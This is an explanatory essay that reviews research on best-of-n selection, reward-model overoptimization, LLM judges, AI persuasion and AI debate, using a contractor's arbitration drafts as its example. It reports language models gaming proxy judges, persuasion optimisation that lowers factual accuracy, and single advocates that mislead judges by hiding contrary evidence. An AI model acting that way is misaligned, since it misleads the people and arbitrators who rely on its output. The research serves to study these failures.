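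The same team also generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When a reward model called Tulu picked the answer, accuracy peaked at 64 drafts, with no statistically clear fall after that. When the researchers showed Tulu only the answer, without the question, accuracy peaked at four drafts and then fell by six points. That test also changed the usual chat format. When the researchers kept the format and masked the question, accuracy peaked at 96 drafts and barely fell afterwards, so the change of format may have caused much of the earlier fall. A contractor using the same chatbot to judge the same drafts could therefore get a very different safe number of drafts by pasting them in differently.

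Most of the newer reward models showed no fall within the range tested, which fits poorly with *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that presents the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. A fall may still appear later, since testing a pool of 32 answers can't show what happens at 1,000, and Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the pool. But few people would ask a chatbot for more than 32 versions of a letter, and at that scale a decline looks more like a risk with particular tasks and judges than a general rule.

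### Better judges, better writers

In the gold-model experiments, β fell steadily as the proxies grew, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that larger proxies are more robust. A plausible explanation is that a larger model learns finer distinctions from the same comparisons, so its scores stay reasonable over a wider range of answers.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Their test loss, which measures how badly they predict preferences, averaged 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684 and didn't improve the gold score, because the proxies needed a wider range of examples.

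Larger proxies generally improved faster above the threshold, but they didn't reach it much sooner. Gao and colleagues say this contradicted some of their other internal results and might be a quirk of the setup.

Making the writing model larger had little effect on overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which compared writers of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger writer started from better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. One possible explanation is that best-of-n selects roughly the top sixteenth of a writer's drafts however good they are overall, so a better writer improves all the drafts without making the selection more extreme.

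In an online summary, Gao and colleagues call this evidence very preliminary, and it rests on two writer models, both weak by current standards. A modern chatbot that knows the criteria may well write to meet them from the first draft, so even a single unselected draft would already be partly optimized for the judge.

### How much the judge has seen

The contractor's dispute is about late drawings and a broken crane, and a general-purpose judge may have learned from very few comparisons involving disputes like this. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much selection a given amount of training data can support.

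They start from a simplified model in which the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and any one prompt makes a fraction p of those answers relevant. The proxy has learned from M comparisons, and the KL divergence may not exceed a budget K. Then the average gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits. K matters because, as with noise, quality can't rise faster than the square root of the selection pressure. The other limit comes from the judge's information. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In the model, the judge has no information about any other answer, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The highest of many normally distributed scores grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their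 number.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K leaves possible gains unrealized, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, where K is about log n − 1, the number of drafts can therefore rise roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

Suppose the contractor's judge learned from 300,000 comparisons, and one possible answer in 10,000 is relevant to a construction delay. Then pM is 30, and the upper limit on the gain stops rising at about 165 drafts. If only one in 100,000 is relevant, it stops rising at about 18 drafts, and the gain is at most two standard deviations. The real gain could be much smaller. The paper also proves a minimum gain that a well-designed procedure can reach, but only if p√(2M) is at least 4. It is below 0.1 in both cases. The contractor also can't look up p, which is a stylized measure of how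 far experience with some prompts carries over to others.

The experiments accompanying the theory scale up Gao and colleagues' design. The gold model has 70 billion parameters. The proxies are open models from the Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and, for each proxy, recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

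This peak rose with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, that formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth with √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than the square root of log M when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, the square root of log M fitted better in statistical tests. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is firmer than the evidence for the exact formula. According to the fitted curve, going from 150,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak about three-quarters as much as going from 600 to 1,200, but takes 250 times as many additional comparisons.

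The trend also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels, and even though the gold scores weren't exactly normal, as the theory assumes they are. But the researchers found the best n for each proxy by using the gold model, which the contractor doesn't have. The results therefore show what a well-chosen number of drafts can achieve, but the contractor can't use them to find that number.

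The data came from general chatbot use. About a third of the training prompts concerned coding, 8% mathematics and 7% creative writing, and more than half had no topic label. The larger data sets added more prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so they also covered more subjects. This suits the contractor's question fairly well, because a judge trained on few disputes mainly lacks relevant variety in its training data.

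A party with an unusual dispute should keep n small, or find a judge with relevant experience, before paying for hundreds of drafts. The theory applies less directly to a chatbot that marks drafts on request, because its general training probably included many contracts and court judgments, none of which count towards M. That training may have covered construction delays in detail without including a single comparison of two position statements.

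### Picking the best of four

A chatbot could also judge the contractor's drafts poorly at n = 4, long before any overoptimization, and ordinary accuracy figures might hide this. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the gain from having a judge choose among four answers to the same prompt. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The answers came from two sizes of Llama, an open model family, one of them with two sets of instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100.

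The reference score was a number between 0 and 1 that an earlier evaluation project had stored with each answer. Landesberg uses these scores without going back to votes or collecting new ratings, and acknowledges that they are only a proxy for true quality. Across all prompts and answers, GPT-5's marks correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would find acceptable. But picking the answer with the highest mark achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain over a random pick, where 100% means always finding the best of the four answers. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

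Most of the agreement between GPT-5's marks and the reference scores was about which prompts had good answers. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's marks. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. These figures imply that differences between prompts contribute about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47, while the ranking of answers to the same prompt contributes only 0.06.

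Someone who tested the contractor's chatbot on statements from a hundred disputes could be misled in the same way. The chatbot and arbitrators would both tend to give high marks to statements in well-documented cases and low marks to statements in hopeless ones, and the correlation would look impressive. But the contractor's sixteen drafts all rely on the same site diary, so the ability to tell a strong case from a weak one doesn't help in choosing among them.

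Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (main test) | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

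In every row, the share of the gain is close to the correlation within a prompt. This fits the normal-noise formula, which predicts that a judge with correlation ρ achieves ρ times the gain of a perfect judge. The formula therefore seems to work quite well for four drafts, if ρ is measured on drafts of the same text.

GPT-5.2 did far better than the others, and current models may do better still. But high agreement with a reference score can reflect skill or shared error. If a related model had helped produce the reference, some of GPT-5.2's success would come from making the same mistakes, and its score wouldn't show how much.

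Ties were a large part of the problem with GPT-5 as a judge. It used only about twenty different marks, and two answers to the same prompt got the same mark 67% of the time. In 99% of cases at least two answers tied for the top mark, so the choice between them was random. Ties also limit selection pressure. If a chatbot gives its top mark to a quarter of all the drafts it sees, picking at random among those applies at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, of selection pressure, about as much as choosing the best of ten without ties. A contractor who uses such a judge on a thousand drafts is protected from overoptimization but wastes most of the drafts.

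Landesberg reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% by averaging five marks for each answer, and accuracy rose by three percentage points. GPT-5 achieved 61.2% of the possible gain when it compared two answers directly, up from 21.1%, although the test included some very easy pairs. Direct comparison did worse than separate marks for both models tested when there were four answers and every pair was compared, in trials of 100 and 40 prompts.

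The four answers in the main test came from different models or instructions, whereas the contractor's drafts all come from one chatbot and one prompt. A small trial matched the contractor's situation, with GPT-4.1-mini choosing among four answers from a single Llama model and GPT-5.2 supplying the reference scores. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the reference scores, but its choices achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain. The trial used just 24 prompts, so the 2.2% figure could easily be far off. Still, it suggests that the contractor may gain almost nothing from choosing among four drafts that are much alike.

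### If the gold model were the arbitrator

Gao and colleagues print the answers that one of their small proxies chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

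They point out that single questions don't follow the smooth curve that appears in averages over many. On this question, quality peaked at ten answers, collapsed, and then, according to the gold model, recovered to a new high. The contractor has only one dispute, so even a well-measured average peak would be a weak guide to what happens with these drafts. The pothole example also shows that the gold model makes mistakes, which the experiment counts as truth.

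In the contractor's case, the gold model stands for both merit and the deciding judge. It is a reasonable substitute for predicting how an AI arbitrator would respond. The falling gold score then means that a party who selects too hard starts to lose with the arbitrator's system, which would naturally discourage the practice. But the proxies were trained on the gold model's own preferences and differed from it only because they were smaller or had seen too little data. The contractor's chatbot has never seen the arbitrator's decisions, so the two might diverge sooner. Or they may share errors, in which case the contractor's results would keep improving well past the point where the experiments show a fall.

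The gold model is a much worse substitute for merit. The prompts in these experiments were general instructions, and nobody had to change their mind, hear from an opponent or award money. Like the proxy, the gold model received only the prompt and the answer. If the contractor's drafts were tested the same way, neither model would have the site diary. Both could then give the higher score to draft 11, which blames the drawings for all forty days, and the experiment would record its selection as a gain in quality.

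## Experiments with human readers

People can't score tens of thousands of drafts as a gold model can, so most experiments with human readers compare two or three versions of a text instead of measuring how quality changes across the full range of n. Their advantage is that the ratings don't come from a model related to the one that chose the draft.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

An early experiment in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured how human preference changed with selection pressure. The experiment used reward models trained on people's choices between short summaries of Reddit posts. A writing model produced up to 2,048 summaries of a post, which allows 6.6 nats of selection pressure. A program then picked one using either a reward model or ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares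 with one written by a person. With ROUGE, human preference peaked at a lower selection pressure and a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and quality then deteriorated much faster.

ROUGE agreed with people about 57% of the time on summaries from an ordinary writing model. On summaries from a model already trained on human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. A measure can therefore help weed out weak drafts but be useless for choosing among good ones, which is mostly what a contractor with a modern chatbot needs to do.

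The reward models could also read the original post, whereas the contractor's chatbot has no site diary. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a human-written summary, the larger reward model chose the correct version 97.2% of the time. The final reward models had also been trained on summaries that earlier versions had picked from as many as 512 candidates, so people had already had a chance to mark down whatever those versions overrated. A bias towards length remained. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

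Stiennon and colleagues saw the largest drop in quality when they trained writing models to raise the score of an earlier reward model. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, people's ratings fell further below the reward model's predictions, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The team also found that best-of-n and training gave summaries of similar quality when they reached the same average score. Quality apparently depends on how far the score has risen, and choosing among sixteen drafts raises it only modestly.

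In 2021 OpenAI, where Stiennon and colleagues worked, used best-of-64 selection for WebGPT, a model that searched the web before answering questions. But summaries and answers are meant to inform, and their readers and writers mostly want the same thing.

### Twenty edits of one draft

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) tried selection on fiction, non-fiction and product marketing, where style matters more. GPT-4o and a Llama model wrote a total of 100 first drafts. The model that wrote each draft, now trained for editing, then produced 20 edited versions of it. For each one, it listed weak phrases, proposed replacements and put them into the text.

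A separate scoring model rated every edit from 1 to 10. It was trained on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that experts had edited, with quality scores from before and after editing. The researchers discarded any edit that scored lower than the first draft. Nine professional writers then compared three versions of each text: the first draft, a randomly chosen remaining edit, and the highest-scoring edit. Three of the writers ranked each set by overall quality, and they were not asked to check facts.

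The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. The random edit ranked 0.17 better than the first draft, and the best of twenty ranked another 0.51 better. Selection therefore improved the rank about three times as much as editing did. Its true share of the improvement is probably larger, because the lowest scorers had already been removed from the pool that the random edit came from.

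Writers also agreed with the scoring model more often when the score gap was larger. When two versions differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. When they differed by more than three points, that rose to 80%. Someone using this scoring model could treat a half-point lead as close to a tie and choose between those drafts on something else, such as which one is easier to support with documents. The contractor doesn't have comparable agreement rates for a chatbot's marks out of ten.

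The proxy judge in this experiment was close to an ideal match for the deciding judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited the nine writers through the mailing lists of leading creative writing programmes, and the scoring model had learned from edits by people with similar training. The result shows that a model can learn that group's taste and select for it, but not how much of the gain is quality that other readers would recognize. The preference for the selected edits held in all three kinds of writing and for both models, but was stronger for fiction, which made up most of the scoring model's training data.

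One of the printed examples is a novelist's memory of handing a first book to a father. The first draft scored 3.30, the random edit 4.43 and the best edit 6.84, and the writers ranked the best edit first and the first draft last. The best edit is much tighter, but it also adds a mention of how much death loomed over the narrator. That is harmless in the literary prose the writers were judging, but in a position statement it would be an invented fact, added by an edit that was only supposed to improve the wording.

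All twenty edits started independently from the same first draft. In repeated revision, by contrast, a model rewrites a text, gets a judge's comments and rewrites it again. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a study of this kind of loop in essay editing, by Pan, He, Bowman and Feng (2024), for the warning that the writing model may come to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses. Choosing the best of twenty can make a given draft at most twenty times as likely as it would be in a single attempt. Revision has no such limit, because the judge's comments can lead the model to a text it would almost never have produced without them. A contractor who asks a chatbot to improve one statement ten times may therefore get a text much further from ordinary drafts than one who picks the best of ten.

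### What a chatbot would have picked

The contractor's judge is a general chatbot, and Chakrabarty and colleagues tested several of those on the same task. Their benchmark combines five collections of paired texts, with 4,729 judgments, and the chatbot has to pick the better-written text in each pair. GPT-4o scored 40.9% and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, scored 51.7%, where guessing would score 50%.

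These averages hide large differences between the collections.

| Judge | All five collections | Author vs AI imitation | Versions of AI drafts, ranked by writers | Votes by the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 7.5% | 37.8% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.0% | 31.5% | 39.2% | 57.0% |
| o1 | 51.7% | 25.8% | 39.8% | 56.7% |
| o3 | 64.3% | 67.7% | 41.4% | 59.6% |
| Model trained on expert edits | 74.3% | 99.8% | 72.6% | 51.0% |

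GPT-4o scored 7.5%, which means it nearly always preferred an AI imitation to a paragraph by an award-winning author. No reader compared these pairs, and the researchers counted the author's paragraph as the better one. A commercial detector of AI text got every pair right without judging quality, so the trained model's near-perfect score may partly reflect an ability to recognize AI text.

The versions of AI drafts are better evidence for the contractor, who also has to choose among machine-written texts. Professional writers had ranked these versions, and every chatbot agreed with their rankings less often than chance would predict, including o3, which improved a lot elsewhere. Position bias can't explain this, because each pair appeared in both orders and a judge that always chose the first text would have scored exactly 50%. The chatbots must have consistently favored something that the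 writers disliked.

Selecting with such a judge does harm from the start. If quality and score follow a joint normal distribution, a judge that ranks a share a of pairs correctly has a correlation with quality of

ρ = sin(π(a − ½)).

GPT-4o's 37.8% corresponds to a ρ of about −0.37. By the formula for ordinary noise, the draft it rates highest out of sixteen would be 0.66 standard deviations worse than an average draft, and the one it rates highest out of a thousand would be 1.21 worse. If the model trained on expert edits chose from sixteen, its choice would be 1.15 better than average. A contractor who used GPT-4o as the judge but wanted to please professional writers would do better to send the draft it rated lowest.

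These figures are only illustrative, because sixteen drafts from one prompt may differ in other ways than an AI draft and its edited versions do, and all four chatbots are now old. Giving GPT-4o five worked examples raised its overall score to 54.3%, but adding more examples didn't raise it further. The prompt therefore matters, but a contractor who simply asks which draft is best has little reason to trust the chatbot's judgment of style.

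The last column of the table covers a collection where members of the public had voted on chatbot answers. As judges, the chatbots did slightly better than chance there, while the model trained on expert edits was almost exactly at chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues think that noise in the votes may explain why every judge did poorly. But the public may also like some of what professional writers cut. If so, whether the contractor should use GPT-4o or the expert-trained model depends on who reads the statement, and an arbitrator's AI system might rate text much as GPT-4o does.

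### Replies chosen to change minds

Unlike the experiments described so far, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested whether a language model could change people's opinions, which is much closer to the contractor's problem. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings, in points. The experiments covered 707 issues and involved 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

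To select replies, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation in progress would be. The writing model produced 12 candidate replies at each turn in the second experiment (1.57 nats per reply) and 20 in the third (2.05 nats per reply). The participant saw only the candidate with the highest predicted effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the deciding judge's verdict separately from merit. The verdict was the participant's change of opinion, and they measured merit by the accuracy of the model's factual claims. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from all the conversations, and a version with web search rated each from 0 to 100, with anything above 50 counting as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

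Selection worked best with two open Llama models, which the researchers had trained for ordinary chat. Without selection, these models moved opinions by 7.3 points. Choosing among 12 replies added 2.32 points, or about a third. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, or about one more inaccurate claim in every 45. This was mild gaming, if gaming means that merit falls with selection and merit means accuracy.

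In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that selection raised the persuasive effect of the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, from roughly 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. A party with a cheap model and a good scorer can thus compensate for lacking the best model. But this scorer was trained on tens of thousands of measured changes of opinion, and the contractor has nothing comparable.

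Selection took place at every reply, so its pressure added up. A typical conversation had about seven replies, and seven choices among twelve candidates amount to about 11 nats, slightly more than the 10 nats Gao and colleagues reached with 60,000 answers. The comparison is loose, since each choice was mild and the participant's next message could change the subject. Still, persuasion had not collapsed under more total pressure than a contractor choosing one document could ever apply. Neither experiment varied the number of candidates for the same model, so neither shows where persuasion would peak or how accuracy would change with fifty candidates.

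A position statement is also a single message rather than a conversation, and the researchers didn't test selection on single messages. In the same experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.94 points more. The participants heard only one side, while an arbitrator also hears from the owner, who can point to the broken crane.

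### Why stronger models gained less

Selection hardly helped commercial models that their developers had already trained heavily. In the second experiment, choosing among 12 replies changed the persuasive effect of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 by an average of −0.08 points, indistinguishable from zero. In the third, choosing among 20 replies added 0.80 points for GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o. The weighted average gain across both experiments was 0.63 points, about 6% of the 9.8-point effect without selection.

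Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less to choose from. Under the normal-noise formula, the expected highest of 12 standard normal scores is 1.63, and the highest of 20 is 1.87. If the scorer were equally good at ranking both kinds of reply, and conversations were equally long, gains of 2.32 points for the Llama models and 0.80 for the commercial models would mean that the commercial models' replies varied in persuasiveness about 30% as much as the Llama models' did. That seems possible for models trained towards one preferred way of answering, and it fits the repetitive metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected.

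There are other possible explanations. The scorer may be worse at ranking replies that are all fairly persuasive, much as ROUGE stopped being useful on good summaries. Or there may be a limit to how much a few minutes of conversation can persuade readers, and the stronger models may already have been close to it. The number of candidates can't explain the difference between the two experiments, because going from 12 to 20 should increase a gain by only about 15%.

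The smaller figure applies to the contractor, who would use a commercial chatbot. Selecting among such a chatbot's replies gained less than one point out of 100, even with a scorer trained on real changes of opinion.

Hackenburg and colleagues regard their selection results as a lower bound, because all the candidates for a reply came from the same prompt. They had assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, which told the model, for instance, to tell stories or to appeal to the person's moral values. Selecting across prompts would have given the scorer more varied candidates.

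Changing the prompt alone increased persuasiveness about as much as selection did. When the model was told simply to be as persuasive as it could, the average effect was 8.34 points. The most effective of the eight prompts, which told it to present plenty of facts and evidence, raised the average to 10.60. This 27% gain took a few lines of text and no scoring model, so someone who counts the contractor's drafts but never looks at the prompt could easily miss the larger influence.

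Tailoring the text to the reader had a smaller effect. The researchers gave some models and some versions of the scorer the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, sometimes with details such as age and party. The gain averaged 0.43 points across these methods and never exceeded one point. Knowing a little about the arbitrator might therefore help the contractor less than expected, although political opinions may be a poor guide to how arbitrators react.

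### More claims and less accuracy

Across the eight prompts, models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. The correlation was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Across all the experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect that the conditions produced, and 75% among the commercial models.

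Selection also increased the number of claims. For the Llama models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. For the commercial models in the third experiment, 0.32 extra claims would account for 0.10 of the 0.80 points. The rate comes from comparing prompts and may not apply to selection. But unless it is several times too low, most of the gain came from something else, perhaps better-chosen claims or a better answer to what the person had just said. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasize the number of claims as the main mechanism, which seems right for the prompts, but the evidence is weaker for selection.

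Accuracy tended to fall when persuasion rose, but the two didn't always go together.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting among 12 replies (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on successful conversations (Llama) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling the larger Llama model to fabricate | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

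In the second row, the researchers used the same kind of data to train the writing model to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, rather than to select replies. Accuracy improved and persuasion barely changed. The third row compares two releases of one commercial model. The developer's training increased persuasion far more than selection did, and also reduced accuracy far more. The prompt that asked for facts similarly reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

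Lower accuracy could make a text more persuasive, since a writer can make an invented statistic as impressive as they like. It could also be a side effect, if a model that makes more claims or more specific ones gets more of them wrong. To test this, the researchers gave the larger Llama model the prompt that asked for facts, but told it to use made-up information (last row of the table). Its claims were less accurate than with the standard version of that prompt, but it was no more persuasive.

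The drop of 2.51 percentage points is slightly larger than the drop caused by selection, though it may seem small for a test of fabrication. If false claims had produced the 2.32 points that selection gained, a similar increase in false claims should have produced a visible gain here too. The 95% interval for the effect, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about −1.7 to +0.3 points, so any gain was probably small. The researchers also compared all the conditions in their experiments and found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. However, a model told to fabricate may invent clumsier claims than a scorer would pick from a dozen candidates.

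Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the language model, prompt and other settings. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30.0% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average conversation. Readers therefore saw nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, and the reason for the errors hardly matters to them. The preprint reported 22.1 claims and 29.7%, but the selection results are the same in both versions.

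False claims seem to be mostly a side effect rather than what wins people over, so the contractor could check the drafts against the diary, discard every one with an unsupported claim, choose among the rest, and probably lose little persuasiveness. The Llama results support this. Selection and training on successful conversations showed no significant interaction in their effects on persuasion, and if their effects on accuracy also add up, a model with both would be about 2.6 points more persuasive than the original and about 2.7 percentage points more accurate. An accuracy check would still miss misleading combinations of true claims. The experiments' accuracy figures wouldn't reflect these either, because each claim was rated separately.

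## Arguments tested against known facts

Fact-checkers can rate every claim in a political conversation, as Hackenburg and colleagues had a model do, but those ratings don't show whether the listener ended up with the right opinion. To measure that, researchers need disputes whose answer they know and the judge doesn't. They can then count wins for the right and wrong sides separately and see which side selection helps. When nobody knows the answer, the next best option is to check every claim against a fixed file of evidence and see whether writers who win more also invent more.

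### Two debaters and a hidden story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built debates from reading-comprehension questions about old science-fiction stories, each with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Everyone who had read the story without a time limit had chosen the right answer, but fewer than half of those given only 45 seconds had.

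Two copies of a language model read a story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it over three rounds, in at most 150 words a turn. The judge, either a person or another model, saw the arguments but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text.

At every turn, each debater wrote 16 arguments. GPT-4-Turbo, which hadn't seen the story either, read each one next to a placeholder for the opponent's argument and estimated the probability that the debater was right. The argument with the highest estimate went into the debate. The building contractor selects from sixteen position statements in much the same way, but in the debate the opponent selects too.

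For comparison, the researchers had a single advocate argue for one answer, which was correct half the time, while the judge asked questions.

| Judge | Accuracy with the question only | With a single advocate | With two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When two copies of the same model debate, the judge's accuracy equals the win rate of the side arguing for the correct answer. That side therefore won 76% of debates with the model judge and 88% with human judges.

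Khan and colleagues plot the win rates of single advocates without printing them, but the accuracy figures reveal the difference. If advocates for the right answer win a share r of the time and advocates for the wrong answer a share w, accuracy is (r + 1 − w)/2, so

r − w = 2 × accuracy − 1.

An advocate arguing for the truth did only 8 percentage points better than one arguing against it when the judge was a model, compared with 56 points better when the judges were human.

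These results all come from best-of-16 selection, so they don't show how much selection contributed. The researchers measured that with a tournament of 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection or revision. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 selection beat the same model without selection 77% of the time, averaged over both sides of each question. GPT-4-Turbo gained little from choosing among more than a few arguments. The best of 16 beat the best of 4 in 53% of debates, and the best of 32 beat the best of 8 in 51%.

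Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The more persuasive the debaters had been in the tournament, the more often the judge chose the right answer. Much of this trend reflects differences between the language models, which affected persuasiveness the most, but accuracy also rose with persuasiveness among debaters that used only best-of-n. With a single advocate, more selection made the judge less accurate.

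### Why the truth might gain from selection

One argument for two-sided selection assumes that true claims are easier to support. A story usually contains more passages that fit the right answer than fit the wrong one, and often a passage that rules the wrong one out. If the side defending the right answer writes only one draft, it may miss that passage and lose despite having the better case. If both sides choose among many drafts, the judge compares cases that are closer to the strongest each side could make.

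Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose the persuasiveness of each side's drafts follows a normal distribution, and drafts from the side that is right are on average half a standard deviation more persuasive. Each side submits either a random draft or the most persuasive of sixteen, and the judge finds for the side whose submission is more persuasive.

| Who selects | Right side wins, if both sides' drafts vary equally | Right side wins, if the wrong side's vary 50% more |
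|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 61% |
| Both | 75% | 35% |
| Only the right side | 98% | 92% |
| Only the wrong side | 13% | 4% |

When both sides' drafts vary equally, two-sided selection helps the truth, because it takes some of the luck out of each submission and the right side's average advantage counts for more. If only one side selects, that side nearly always wins. If chance decides which side it is, the right side wins about 55% of the time, less often than with no selection at all. (It is an accident of the invented numbers that 75% and 55% lie so close to the measured results.)

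In the last column, the wrong side's drafts are still worse on average, but two-sided selection now heavily favours them. The best of sixteen drafts comes from the upper end of the distribution, which is higher for a side whose drafts vary more. For selection to favour the correct side, its best draft has to beat the wrong side's best, and a higher average doesn't guarantee that.

Khan and colleagues found that the scores of the wrong side's sixteen arguments varied more than those of the right side's, so selection could raise the wrong side's scores more. That is some reason to worry, but accuracy still rose. A plausible explanation is that the scorer judged each argument against a placeholder, while the actual judge also read a real opponent's response to it. If an argument scores well because it leaves something out, the opponent may expose the omission in the next round.

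The way developers trained the models may also have favored the truthful side. Debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded, even when told not to, and the researchers spent a lot of effort on prompts and questions that made this rarer. When a debater concedes, the judge looks accurate even though the debate didn't help. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their models tended towards honesty and that debate might work less well with deceptive ones.

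The building dispute doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. The contractor claims forty days and the owner might offer none, but the right award is twenty-five. Neither party is arguing for the right award, so the arbitrator has to find it somewhere between their positions.

### When only one side selects

When a single advocate argued, selection helped advocates for the wrong answer more than advocates for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so selection had more room to improve the defence of incorrect ones. In the extreme case, where an advocate wins every time whichever answer it defends, the verdict is unrelated to the truth and accuracy is 50%.

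The comparison with debate is imperfect because the prompt for single advocates included advice that winning mattered more than absolute honesty, and the standard debater's prompt did not. But the prompt for interactive debates, in which the judge could ask questions, included the same advice, and people judged those debates just as accurately as standard ones, so the wording probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

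The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges. In 74% of the cases where a single advocate had misled the judge, the problem was that the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the advocate. These advocates quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. Judges asked about contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they couldn't tell whether it didn't exist or the advocate was hiding it.

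A contractor puts an arbitrator in the same position by truthfully reporting late drawings and a late finish without mentioning the crane. Checking the quotations wouldn't reveal the omission, because they would all be accurate, but an owner who knows about the crane could point it out.

That protection depends on the quality of the owner's reply. In 67% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often overlooking a decisive one. Human judges were also less accurate when the debaters were weaker. An owner who answers in a hurry, without a lawyer or a capable chatbot, could therefore lose to a contractor with sixteen drafts despite having the better case.

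### When nobody checks the quotations

An opponent can point out an omission, but may not be able to disprove an invented fact if the judge can't look anything up. When Khan and colleagues repeated their experiment without quotations, so that the judge had only the arguments, accuracy fell both for debates and for single advocates. When they allowed only quotations, accuracy was much higher than with the usual mixture of quotations and the model's own prose, so the prose mostly helped the side arguing for the wrong answer.

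With the researchers' early prompts, a model judge evidently ignored the labels showing whether quotations had been verified, since it was just as accurate after the researchers relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified. It began to discount unverified quotations only after they explained the system in detail and told it what to distrust. An arbitration service that checks quotations would have to test whether its AI system acts on the results.

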